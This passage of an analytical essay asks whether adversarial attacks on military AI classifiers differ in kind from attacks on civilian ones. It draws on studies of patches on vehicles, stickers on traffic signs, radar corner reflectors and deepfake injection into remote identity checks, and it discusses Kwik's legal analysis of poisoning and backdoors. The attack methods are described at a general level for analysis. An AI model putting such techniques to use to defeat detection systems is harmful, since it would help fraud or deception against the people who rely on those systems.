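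When the team added patches to the image files, all three detectors' scores fell to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet they made detectors identify the Jeep as two separate objects, but above roughly that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the pattern. Military aircraft often watch from much farther away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields to work from that distance, which rules them out for anything that moves.

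They add that even a patch that worked 99% of the time would not hide a vehicle from video, because at 30 frames a second the detector would still find it in one frame every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is doubtful, since neighbouring frames look almost the same and a patch that fools one will probably fool the next. The test also covered only one vehicle, a Jeep, at one site, and one detector often mistook it for a building even without a patch. The finding about altitude is more reliable than the 3.3-second estimate, because it follows from how little detail a distant camera records. Even when the enemy chooses the pattern, the drone's operator chooses the height and angle from which the camera sees it.

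### Stop signs and four commercial cars

Car makers already sell systems that read road signs, so researchers can test attacks on finished products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well such attacks work on other cars.

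The researchers borrowed or rented four popular cars from 2023 and 2024 and rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector. Each attack covers part of the sign with a sticker. The attacker computes the sticker's pattern on a publicly available detection model and hopes that it also fools the car's secret one. The researchers used two public models and two signs, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The team drove past each altered sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

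Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, and each worked in all three runs. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the one used to compute the pattern.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack works at each of n moments with probability p, independently, then

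hiding succeeds with probability pⁿ, and faking with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments. Hiding an object, which must work at all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while faking one, which must work only once, succeeds 97% of the time. Even with a 90% chance at each moment, hiding succeeds only 59% of the time. When Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50–90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model.

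Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The low speed may also have helped by giving the cars more time to spot each sign. The team drove past only hidden signs, and its calculations for one published method suggest that fake signs would succeed two to five times as often.

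The same logic applies to any military system that stores its past detections. A decoy may need to fool the system only once, while a tank has to stay hidden for as long as anyone is looking.

### Hiding without any calculation

The best-known story about fooling a military detector involves no computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, heard it from Phil Root of DARPA and tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, engineers trained a detector for six days on a squad of US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot that carried the detector without being noticed. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle.

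Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a fir tree that he had stripped. Root said the detector missed all eight Marines, although "you could hear them giggling the whole time". A human guard would have caught them at once. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the Marines didn't need to look unsuspicious, which made their task far easier.

Eight attempts are too few to rule out a detector with a 31% chance of catching each Marine, since all eight would still get through about one time in 20. The two under the box should probably count as one attempt, which weakens the result further. A fair test would also count how often the detector caught Marines who simply walked up to it that day. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the episode doesn't indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone since. It does illustrate a common failure, in which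 a program trained on people walking fails to detect people who move in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues compared crude and computed methods directly. They altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers in four ways and tested a speaker-identification program on them.

| Alteration | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise that people can't hear | 70% |
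| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second) | 32% |

Reducing the sampling rate by 10% made speaker recognition much less accurate, and listeners couldn't hear the difference. The comparison put the computed noise at some disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that recognise speakers. In a statistical plot, recordings altered by the crude methods, static or a reduced sampling rate, stood clearly apart from the originals, while those with computed noise were much harder to pick out. But the computed noise stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio.

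From tests like these, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, because cheaper and more practical methods, such as covering a truck with a net, often work better.

This conclusion applies only to hiding. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, citing limited time and resources and the preference of the study's sponsor. They also excluded attacks through the data channel. Their findings are therefore of little use for assessing the Gerbera decoys over Ukraine, or an enemy who has gained access to the video link.

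### Several sensors at once

Synthetic aperture radar, which works through darkness and cloud, builds a detailed picture of the ground from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's path. An opponent can alter that picture with corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar's pulses straight back and appear as bright spots. Zhang and colleagues simulated the reflectors' effect on a detector they had trained to find and name ten kinds of military vehicle. Without reflectors, the detector scored 57 on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards both finding a vehicle and naming it correctly. With a simulated reflector one foot wide on each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its score recovered to 56.

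Reflectors also draw attention to the place they are meant to protect. Zhang and colleagues thought transmitters could do more, since they can add noise or false objects anywhere in a radar picture and would fool people as well as programs. The enemy would have to track the radar very accurately to do this, and the team did not test the idea.

The team also did not test its main recommendation, which is to combine cameras, radar and intercepted radio signals. It tested cameras, radar and voices separately and argued that an enemy would find it much harder to deceive them all together. A printed patch, for example, does not affect radar. But the benefit depends on how the system combines its sensors.

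| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Real vehicle stays hidden | Decoy passes as real |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| At least two detect it | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| All three detect it | 65.7% | 2.7% |

The rule that protects best against hiding is the worst against decoys, and vice versa. An army that relied only on a study of hiding might adopt the first rule and waste its missiles on dummies.

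The sensors' errors may not be independent either. Zhang and colleagues discuss a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was crossing the road with a bicycle at night, away from a crossing. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would step into the car's path. By their account, two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among the sensors would also have failed. Nobody was trying to deceive that car, but an opponent could make several sensors fail together on purpose, for instance by putting a net over a truck and keeping its radio silent.

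Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep a running record of each object and update it with data from every sensor. The cars that remember road signs do something similar with a single camera. Such a record makes hiding harder, but it may also preserve a decoy that has fooled one sensor.

### A false call at Pokrovsk

In October 2026, War on the Rocks, a US website on military affairs, published an account of signal deception in battle. Its author worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. On the night of 5 January 2025, the command post did not know whether Ukrainian forces still held a trench at nearby Kotlyne. Knowing that the Russians were listening, the author radioed for help, pretending to be inside the trench. The law of war generally allows this sort of trick.

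Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker and searching the trench with a third person, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. The author concluded that the Russians had taken the position and sent its occupants to investigate the call. The timing makes that plausible, but it was a single event, and the soldiers might have come out for another reason.

The Ukrainians controlled only one signal, the call. The Russians could hear it, but they also held the trench and could check it on foot. The Ukrainians had a drone camera overhead, and the Russians had not staged the scene it showed. If the Russians had suspected a trick, they could have stayed in the bunker, and the drone would have shown an empty trench.

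The author proposes using such deception against automated systems that detect and classify targets. The author founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so gains if readers accept the proposal, but is open about the article's limits. The article describes how people reacted to a fake call, and the author calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Outsiders can't see what such classifiers decide, and a false signature may work only until the enemy has retrained its classifiers on confirmed examples.

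The author's figures also suggest that placing objects can be expensive. A high-end inflatable armoured vehicle costs between $10,000 and $100,000, while a small attack drone costs about $400 before its sensor and explosives. A decoy that uses up only one such drone loses money, unlike an airborne decoy that draws fire from expensive missiles. The author knows of no documented ground use of radio decoys cheap enough to match the drones. A costly decoy may still be worthwhile if it lets real troops move.

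### Identity checks from home

Banks and government offices increasingly let people prove who they are from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and then films their face with a phone or laptop, and a program judges whether the face is live and matches the document. The applicant, who may be cheating, chooses the room, the light, the face and the camera.

An applicant can cheat an identity check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the applicant shows the camera something false. Security Informed (2025) lists photographs of screens and printouts, flat and three-dimensional masks, and videos of other videos. In an injection attack, the applicant bypasses the camera and feeds a false video into the system, for example through software that imitates a camera. According to slides by iProov (2023), a company that sells identity checks, an attacker can present only one object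 at a time but can automate injection almost without limit.

Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) reports that deepfakes, which are faces that AI has generated or altered, account for one in five fraud attempts against biometric checks, and that injection attacks rose by 40% in a year. The data cover more than a billion checks in 195 countries between September 2024 and September 2025, but Entrust cautions that its customers may not mirror the wider market. Like the 40% of Russian drones that are decoys, the one-in-five figure is a share of hostile inputs, not of all checks.

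Other figures are more dramatic but harder to use. iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports that injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose 1,151% in the second half of 2025 and 741% over the year. A rise of 1,151% means about 12.5 times as many attacks, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they rose from 8 to 100 or from 80,000 to a million. iProov and Biometric Update also differ on what the 741% covers. iProov ties it to Apple devices, while Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS* describes it as the overall increase.

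Biometric Update reports a market forecast of 122 million injection attempts in 2026 and more than 301 million in 2028, along with more than 4 billion checks for injection a year. If the last two numbers refer to the same year, about one check in 13 would involve an injected video. That is roughly 500 times the fraud share of European card payments, though it is a forecast and the card figure leaves out fraud that banks stopped. These injection figures mostly come from companies that sell protection against the attacks or from people who study that market, and both have a reason to expect growth.

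The evidence that this technique works is stronger than the evidence of how often attackers use it. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes an analysis of 17 face-swapping tools and related injection methods. Many were imperfect, but some could already impersonate another person convincingly in real time. Attackers increasingly combine these tools with stolen or AI-generated documents. The Biometrics Institute (2026) adds that how attackers deliver a deepfake increasingly matters, as well as how good it looks.

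Remote identity checks in ordinary commerce reach the top two levels of the scale of scene control. The applicant owns the camera and the phone that sends its pictures, and so can reach the data channel without breaking into the bank's network. An enemy trying to replace the video from a surveillance drone, by contrast, has to get into equipment that the other side owns and guards.

The provider can still choose when the check happens, ask the applicant to turn their head, inspect the software that sends the video, and compare the name and document with official records. An applicant can therefore control everything the camera would show but not everything the provider knows.

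### Who owns the sensors

In battle, each side can arrange most of what stands on the ground it holds, including vehicles, nets, dummies and trenches, but the other side decides which sensors to send over it, from what direction and when. Zhang and colleagues considered hiding a vehicle from radar behind a mountain but rejected this as a general method because the side hiding the vehicle can't control the radar's viewing direction. The images also include weather, civilians and the sensor operator's own troops, which the opponent didn't put there.

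How much of the scene the opponent controls varies from place to place. Far behind its own lines, an army can build a whole false camp and leave it standing for weeks. Near the front, drones from both sides watch the same fields, and troops can sometimes walk over and look, as the Russians did at Kotlyne. In the air over Ukraine, Russia chooses the number, type and route of its drones, but it doesn't control what Ukraine's aircraft do or where Ukraine places its radars.

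Some military sources resemble the applicant's phone more than the drone's camera. A ship broadcasts its own position, and an enemy radio operator chooses every word an eavesdropper hears. If an intelligence system relies only on such sources, the opponent can control nearly all of its input without breaking in. The system's owners can reduce that control by checking the signal against something the opponent doesn't supply, such as a satellite picture of the ship.

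An army can also try to remove the sensors it can't deceive. War on the Rocks describes a Ukrainian operation in September 2026 in which the Third Army Corps struck Russian drone-piloting teams and jammed drones while a special unit created false signatures on the battlefield. A deputy commander said jamming helped disrupt or suppress around 20,000 drones. These are the corps' own claims, and they aren't evidence of what the Russians saw or believed. But attacking sensors gives an army more control of the scene in a way that a fraudster at home can't easily copy, since jamming a phone doesn't affect the passport office's records.

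## Whether three measures can show a difference in kind

Two settings can differ in kind either because one has a property that the other lacks or because one lies past a threshold. Someone might say that war differs in the first way simply because an army can destroy a sensor that it can't deceive. The three measures bear on these two cases differently.

The philosopher Mortimer Adler, in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967, reprinted 2007), asked how humans differ from other animals and what follows from each possible answer. In the conference paper *Identity and "The Difference"*, Economos (1968) summarises and criticises the book's account of difference.

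That account separates degree from kind much as the proposed test does, but adds that nothing can lie between two things that differ in kind. For example, every whole number is either odd or even.

An apparent difference in kind is a difference in degree between two things that are far apart, with no intermediate cases available, although some could exist. *The continuity of nature, part 1* (Adler, 1966) compares this to a rainbow with some bands blacked out. The remaining colours look like separate kinds until somebody removes the black.

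A superficial difference in kind is real, but a threshold in some underlying quantity explains it. People can walk on ice and swim in water, yet ice and water consist of the same molecules, which move more vigorously in water. A radical difference in kind is one that no threshold explains. Adler argued that the human capacity for conceptual thought was probably such a difference. In *Intellect* (reprinted 2020), he hesitated to give an example from the rest of nature because he expected somebody could find an underlying difference in degree.

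Under this scheme, the proposed test can't show a radical difference, because the crafted share, the speed of change and scene control all vary by degree. Comparing them can show a difference in degree and, with evidence about how systems behave, a threshold. People who call military AI uniquely dangerous don't need a radical difference, because a superficial one can still matter for safety. Water and steam differ only superficially in Adler's sense, but a boiler designed without regard to that difference would be dangerous.

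Economos pointed out that the definition of a difference in kind is also easy to meet, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. It even makes every object radically different from every other, because no two occupy the same place at the same time. Economos suggested restricting which properties count. For this comparison, it is sensible to count only properties that change how often a classifier fails, or in what way. For example, war has trenches and banking doesn't, but that is relevant only if trenches make classifiers fail differently.

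### Six settings compared

The table rates six settings on the three measures. The ratings are rough judgements, and several depend on a single weak figure. Network defence could count as civilian or military, since both companies and armies defend networks.

| Setting | Crafted share | Speed of change | Scene control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Low: at most 0.015% of completed payments, more among attempts | Mixed: a thief can change an amount in seconds, but an old classifier lost little in ten months | Low: the thief sets the details of one payment |
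| Email | Probably high: sellers of filters put spam in the tens of percent | High: a phishing campaign may last only hours | Middle: the sender writes a whole message, but not the rest of the inbox |
| Remote identity checks | Uncertain: perhaps one check in 13, if a market forecast is right | Uncertain: attacks are increasing, but the counts don't show how fast methods change | High: the applicant can control the whole view and the data channel |
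| Network defence | Low: 0.002% of records in Axelsson's imagined office | High: malware writers test their programs against detectors before attacking | Middle, but high on any machine the intruder has taken over |
| Air defence | Varies: close to zero over Iraq in 2003, possibly tens of percent over Ukraine | Middle: months for a new drone, less for a new flight path | Middle: the enemy chooses its own aircraft and routes |
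| Military logistics | Probably close to zero | Low: parts wear out gradually | Low: the enemy arranges almost nothing |

If war differed in kind on one of these measures, a gap in that column should separate the military settings from the civilian ones. No column shows such a gap. The two military settings are far apart in every column, and on crafted share, military logistics is closer to card payments than to air defence over Ukraine.

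The first column seems to have a gap between hundredths of a percent and tens of percent. Adler would call this an apparent difference, because intermediate shares are clearly possible. The hostile share at an online shop under a password attack passes through all of them as the attacker's software speeds up. There are also some intermediate figures, such as 0.068% for fraud in remote card payments and the forecast of about 8% for injected videos in identity checks. Adler's *The continuity of nature, part 2* describes Darwin's explanation that species look like separate kinds because the varieties between them died out. The gap in the column exists because regulators count payments and air forces count drones, while few organisations publish usable counts for anything in between.

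The order of the settings also changes from column to column. Air defence over Ukraine ranks above network defence on crafted share but below it on speed, and remote identity checks rank above both on scene control. Email is at least level with air defence in all three columns, so the measures don't put air defence clearly beyond email. They don't refute the claim that air defence is unlike anything in civilian life either, because the comparison favours email. Much spam is not crafted, the estimates come from companies that sell filters, and "middle" covers a wide range of scene control.

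A superficial difference in kind would require a threshold with combat on one side and civilian life on the other. Thresholds exist both for learning from bad data and for retraining, but a threshold in one quantity can depend on another quantity. Water at 95 °C boils on a high mountain, where air pressure is lower, but not at sea level. Similarly, the limit on the crafted share depends on how many checked examples the defender has. A share of 40% may be past the limit for one system and manageable for another, so no single share can separate combat from civilian life.

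### The argument from combined measures

The best case for a difference in kind comes from combat settings that are probably harder than air defence. A drone that searches for vehicles near the front may face many decoys, disguises that change within days, and ground that the enemy has arranged, and the enemy can also shoot it down. Spam filters face the first two conditions and identity checks face the third, but perhaps only combat combines all three with an opponent who can destroy the system.

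In Adler's account, three large differences in degree can't add up to a difference in kind. A single property that one thing has and another lacks is enough to make them different in kind, and further such properties only make an observer surer of it. Combining the three differences in degree matters only if the conditions interact and together push a system past a threshold that none would reach alone.

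An invented example shows how they could. Suppose a classifier needs 20 checked examples of a new disguise before it can recognise it. The number it gets is

inputs with the disguise per day × fraction that somebody checks × days until the disguise changes.

If 200 such inputs arrive each day, 10% are checked, and the opponent changes the disguise every ten days, the classifier gets 200 checked examples of each disguise. It gets 40 if the opponent changes the disguise every two days, or if the opponent holds the ground, so that only 2% of the inputs can be checked. Forty is more than enough, but when both happen the classifier gets eight, which is too few to learn a disguise before the opponent changes it.

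The enemy may also destroy the system, for example by shooting down a drone before it can take a second look at a doubtful vehicle, which further reduces the fraction of inputs that anyone checks. If these problems occurred together only in combat, there would be a real threshold between war and civilian life, and defences that work in banks could fail at the front for a reason that no test in a bank had revealed.

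The crafted share has the opposite effect in this example. If the enemy used the disguise two and a half times as often, the defender would again have 20 examples. A high crafted share still causes more misses and makes unchecked data less reliable, but it also gives the defender more examples to learn from. A case that is high on all three measures is therefore not necessarily the worst.

Some civilian defenders also fall short of the 20 examples. An intruder may write a program for one company and use it once, so the company gets one example, and only if somebody finds the program. Destruction isn't unique to war either. Criminals disable a hospital's systems when they encrypt its computers and demand a ransom.

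Military uses also vary too much to all fall on one side of the threshold. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had many friendly aircraft to identify and very few enemy missiles, and a defence ministry's mail filter receives much the same spam as any other filter. Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks designed to hide objects are infeasible even in combat, partly because the attacker would need to know too much about the system.

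A defender of the claim can reply that this variety proves little, because an average hides the combat cases that matter. Suppose an army runs 95 classifiers in offices and depots, each with a crafted share of 0.01%, and five at the front, each with a share of 30%. The average is 1.5%, which matches none of them, and a general who planned around it would be badly prepared at the front.

The reply is correct, but it narrows the claim from "military AI is different in kind" to "five of this army's classifiers may be", and the other 95 no longer count as evidence. If the army can use its harshest cases, the comparison should be with the harshest civilian cases, such as the shop on the day of the password attack or the company hit by the tailor-made intrusion. Comparing the worst military cases with an average bank would show a large gap even if the two sides had identical extremes.

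It is hard to say whether combat would still stand apart from civilian uses after a fair comparison. A fair comparison would need counts of disguises, checks and changes for particular classifiers at the front and for the civilian systems under the worst attacks, and armies have good reason to keep such figures secret. The argument from combined measures is plausible, but the evidence so far doesn't establish it.

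### Consequences

The three measures describe how an opponent affects a classifier's inputs, but not what happens when the classifier is wrong. In war, a wrong classification can kill people or start a larger conflict, and that may be what many people mean when they call military AI uniquely dangerous.

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British foreign ministry, considers this kind of harm. It examines how attacks on AI systems could affect strategic stability, meaning roughly that rival states have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. The study looks at credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and argues that the consequences of interference will grow as states rely more on AI for decisions.

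The share of inputs that are hostile doesn't measure these effects. Suppose a country's missile-warning software judges a million harmless objects correctly, then a rival feeds it a false signal and it reports an attack that isn't happening. Only about one input in a million is hostile, but the country's leaders may have minutes to decide whether to respond, and afterwards they may not know whether a rival or a fault caused the alarm. Kunertova also warns that as military AI systems become more complex, their accidents become hard to distinguish from foreign interference.

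Consequences, like the share, don't cleanly separate war from civilian life. The RAND study covers critical national infrastructure as well as military systems, and civilians run many power grids and water supplies. An attack on the software that balances a power grid could do more harm than one on an army's spare-parts system. Kunertova found that escalation would depend on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on whether AI was involved.

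Consequences, measured in money or lives, also vary by degree. Even within banking, ranking by consequences can reverse the ranking by hostile share. Credit transfers have a much lower fraud share than card payments but lose almost four times as much to fraud per payment, so somebody who wanted to protect customers' money would rank transfers as the more serious problem.

Escalation is a better candidate for a difference in kind, because a crisis may turn into a war at a point nobody can locate in advance. That would be a superficial difference in kind in Adler's sense, since a threshold in the severity of events would explain it. Only a few military systems are near that threshold, and some civilian systems may be too.

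### Lawful tricks and crimes

A thief who disguises a payment to get it past a bank commits a crime, but a soldier who inflates a dummy tank usually does not. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

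The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection or requires them to protect someone else, intending to betray that belief. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a fighter who pretends to be wounded and then kills the person who comes to help.

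The legal difference between fooling a bank's camera and fooling a military drone looks like a difference in kind that no measure of inputs could capture. Patterned sunglasses could make both systems misidentify the wearer in exactly the same way. The share of crafted inputs, the speed of change and the wearer's control of the scene could all be equal, but the wearer at the bank would be committing fraud while the wearer facing the drone would be using a lawful trick.

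*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines how the law of war applies to such tricks, covering both inputs that mislead a classifier and training data that an opponent has poisoned. Kwik concludes that they are generally lawful ruses unless they break some other rule. It is harder to decide who must protect civilians when a deceived weapon fires at the wrong target.

Kwik's answer depends on what the person behind the deception intended or could foresee. Using a pattern to make an enemy weapon fire on its own side or on civilians is an attack, and the deceiver takes on an attacker's duties, including aiming only at lawful targets and weighing the expected harm to civilians. If the aim is only to make the weapon waste its shots, the deception is an attack when the deceiver could reasonably foresee injury or damage. A pattern that only hides soldiers is generally not an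 attack, although Kwik notes that it could count as one on a broader reading if it seriously harms the enemy's operations.

Someone who poisons a model's training data long before its use often can't foresee where the weapon will fire, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is more likely to count as one because its author chooses when to trigger it. Whoever counts as the attacker, the army using the weapon must still monitor it and intervene if it unexpectedly endangers civilians.

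Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Suppose an army disrupts an enemy weapon and can foresee, without intending it, that the weapon will start to fire indiscriminately. The manual suggests that an attacker's duties stay with the weapon's user. Kwik would transfer them to the army that disrupted it, because the disruption may rely on a pattern that even a careful user can't see. Otherwise each side could blame the other, and civilians would lose the protection that an attacker owes them.

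A count of crafted inputs does not reflect how differently the law treats them. One patch may make a classifier overlook a soldier, and another may make it mistake a shopper's handbag for a rifle, but each adds one to the count.

The law is unsettled on patterns that make soldiers appear legally protected. If a pattern makes a drone label soldiers as Red Cross staff, the drone will hold its fire, as a human might on seeing a false emblem. Kwik tentatively argues that this isn't perfidy, because the treaty refers to deceiving a human and a machine only executes its program. The case for perfidy is stronger if a human operator sees the false label and calls off the strike. Oddly, Kwik's reading could let soldiers use a printed pattern to gain a protection that they aren't allowed to gain with a painted red cross.

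In both war and peace, however, some deception is lawful and some is not. A person who wears a hat and dark glasses to avoid being recognised in a shop usually breaks no law, while a soldier who misuses a protected emblem to inflict harm commits a war crime. War changes which deceptions are lawful and who is responsible for the results.

The law can also affect the measures. A card thief risks prison for each attempt, while soldiers don't risk prosecution for setting up decoys, so decoys may be more common than if they were illegal. The crafted share would already reflect that effect. The law affects the classifier mainly through how often and how well people deceive it. The legal difference would matter to a court even if the classifier performed identically in both settings.

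### The answer depends on the purpose

Economos asked whether differences in kind depend on the model someone chooses. A gas has a temperature and a single molecule doesn't, but that is partly because physicists define temperature only for large numbers of molecules. Similarly, whether war and civilian life differ in kind depends on which properties a person counts, and that depends on what the person wants to know.

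An engineer who wants to reuse civilian test results needs to know whether a classifier will behave similarly in its new setting. The three measures help with this if the engineer also compares the supply of checked examples in the two settings. The bank tests of late fraud labels are a reasonable guide to a defence ministry's supplier payments, where somebody eventually notices a false invoice, but a poor guide to a military camera when nobody finds out which tanks it missed. Both uses are military, so that label would not help the engineer tell them apart.

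The difference between a ruse and a fraud matters to lawmakers even if both produce the same error, because they have to decide which acts to allow and who is responsible for the results. But they can write special rules for military AI without proving that it is different in kind. Adler feared that if humans differed from animals only in degree, nobody would have a principled reason to treat them differently. People who insist that war is different in kind may have a similar worry about rules for weapons. But the law often draws lines across continuous quantities, such as speed or age. A treaty could set stricter rules for target-selection software because its mistakes kill people, without claiming that its inputs are unlike anything in civilian life.

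Anyone ranking risks has to include the cost of each mistake. Suppose a bank's classifier checks a million payments, 150 of them fraudulent, and misses 1% of the frauds. The expected loss is 1.5 frauds at €76 each, or €114, which is about a hundredth of a cent per payment. On the invented night of air defence, the classifier checked 240 tracks after filtering, including 124 armed drones. If it also missed 1% of the drones, and each missed drone did €1 million of damage, the expected loss would be €1.24 million, or about €5,200 per track.

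Armed drones are about 3,400 times as common among those tracks as frauds are among the payments, but the loss per track is about 45 million times the loss per payment. The rest of the difference comes from the larger loss from each mistake. A rare attack on a civilian system could rank just as high. If a classifier protecting a dam received one hostile input in ten years and missed it, the damage could exceed that of many nights of drone attacks.
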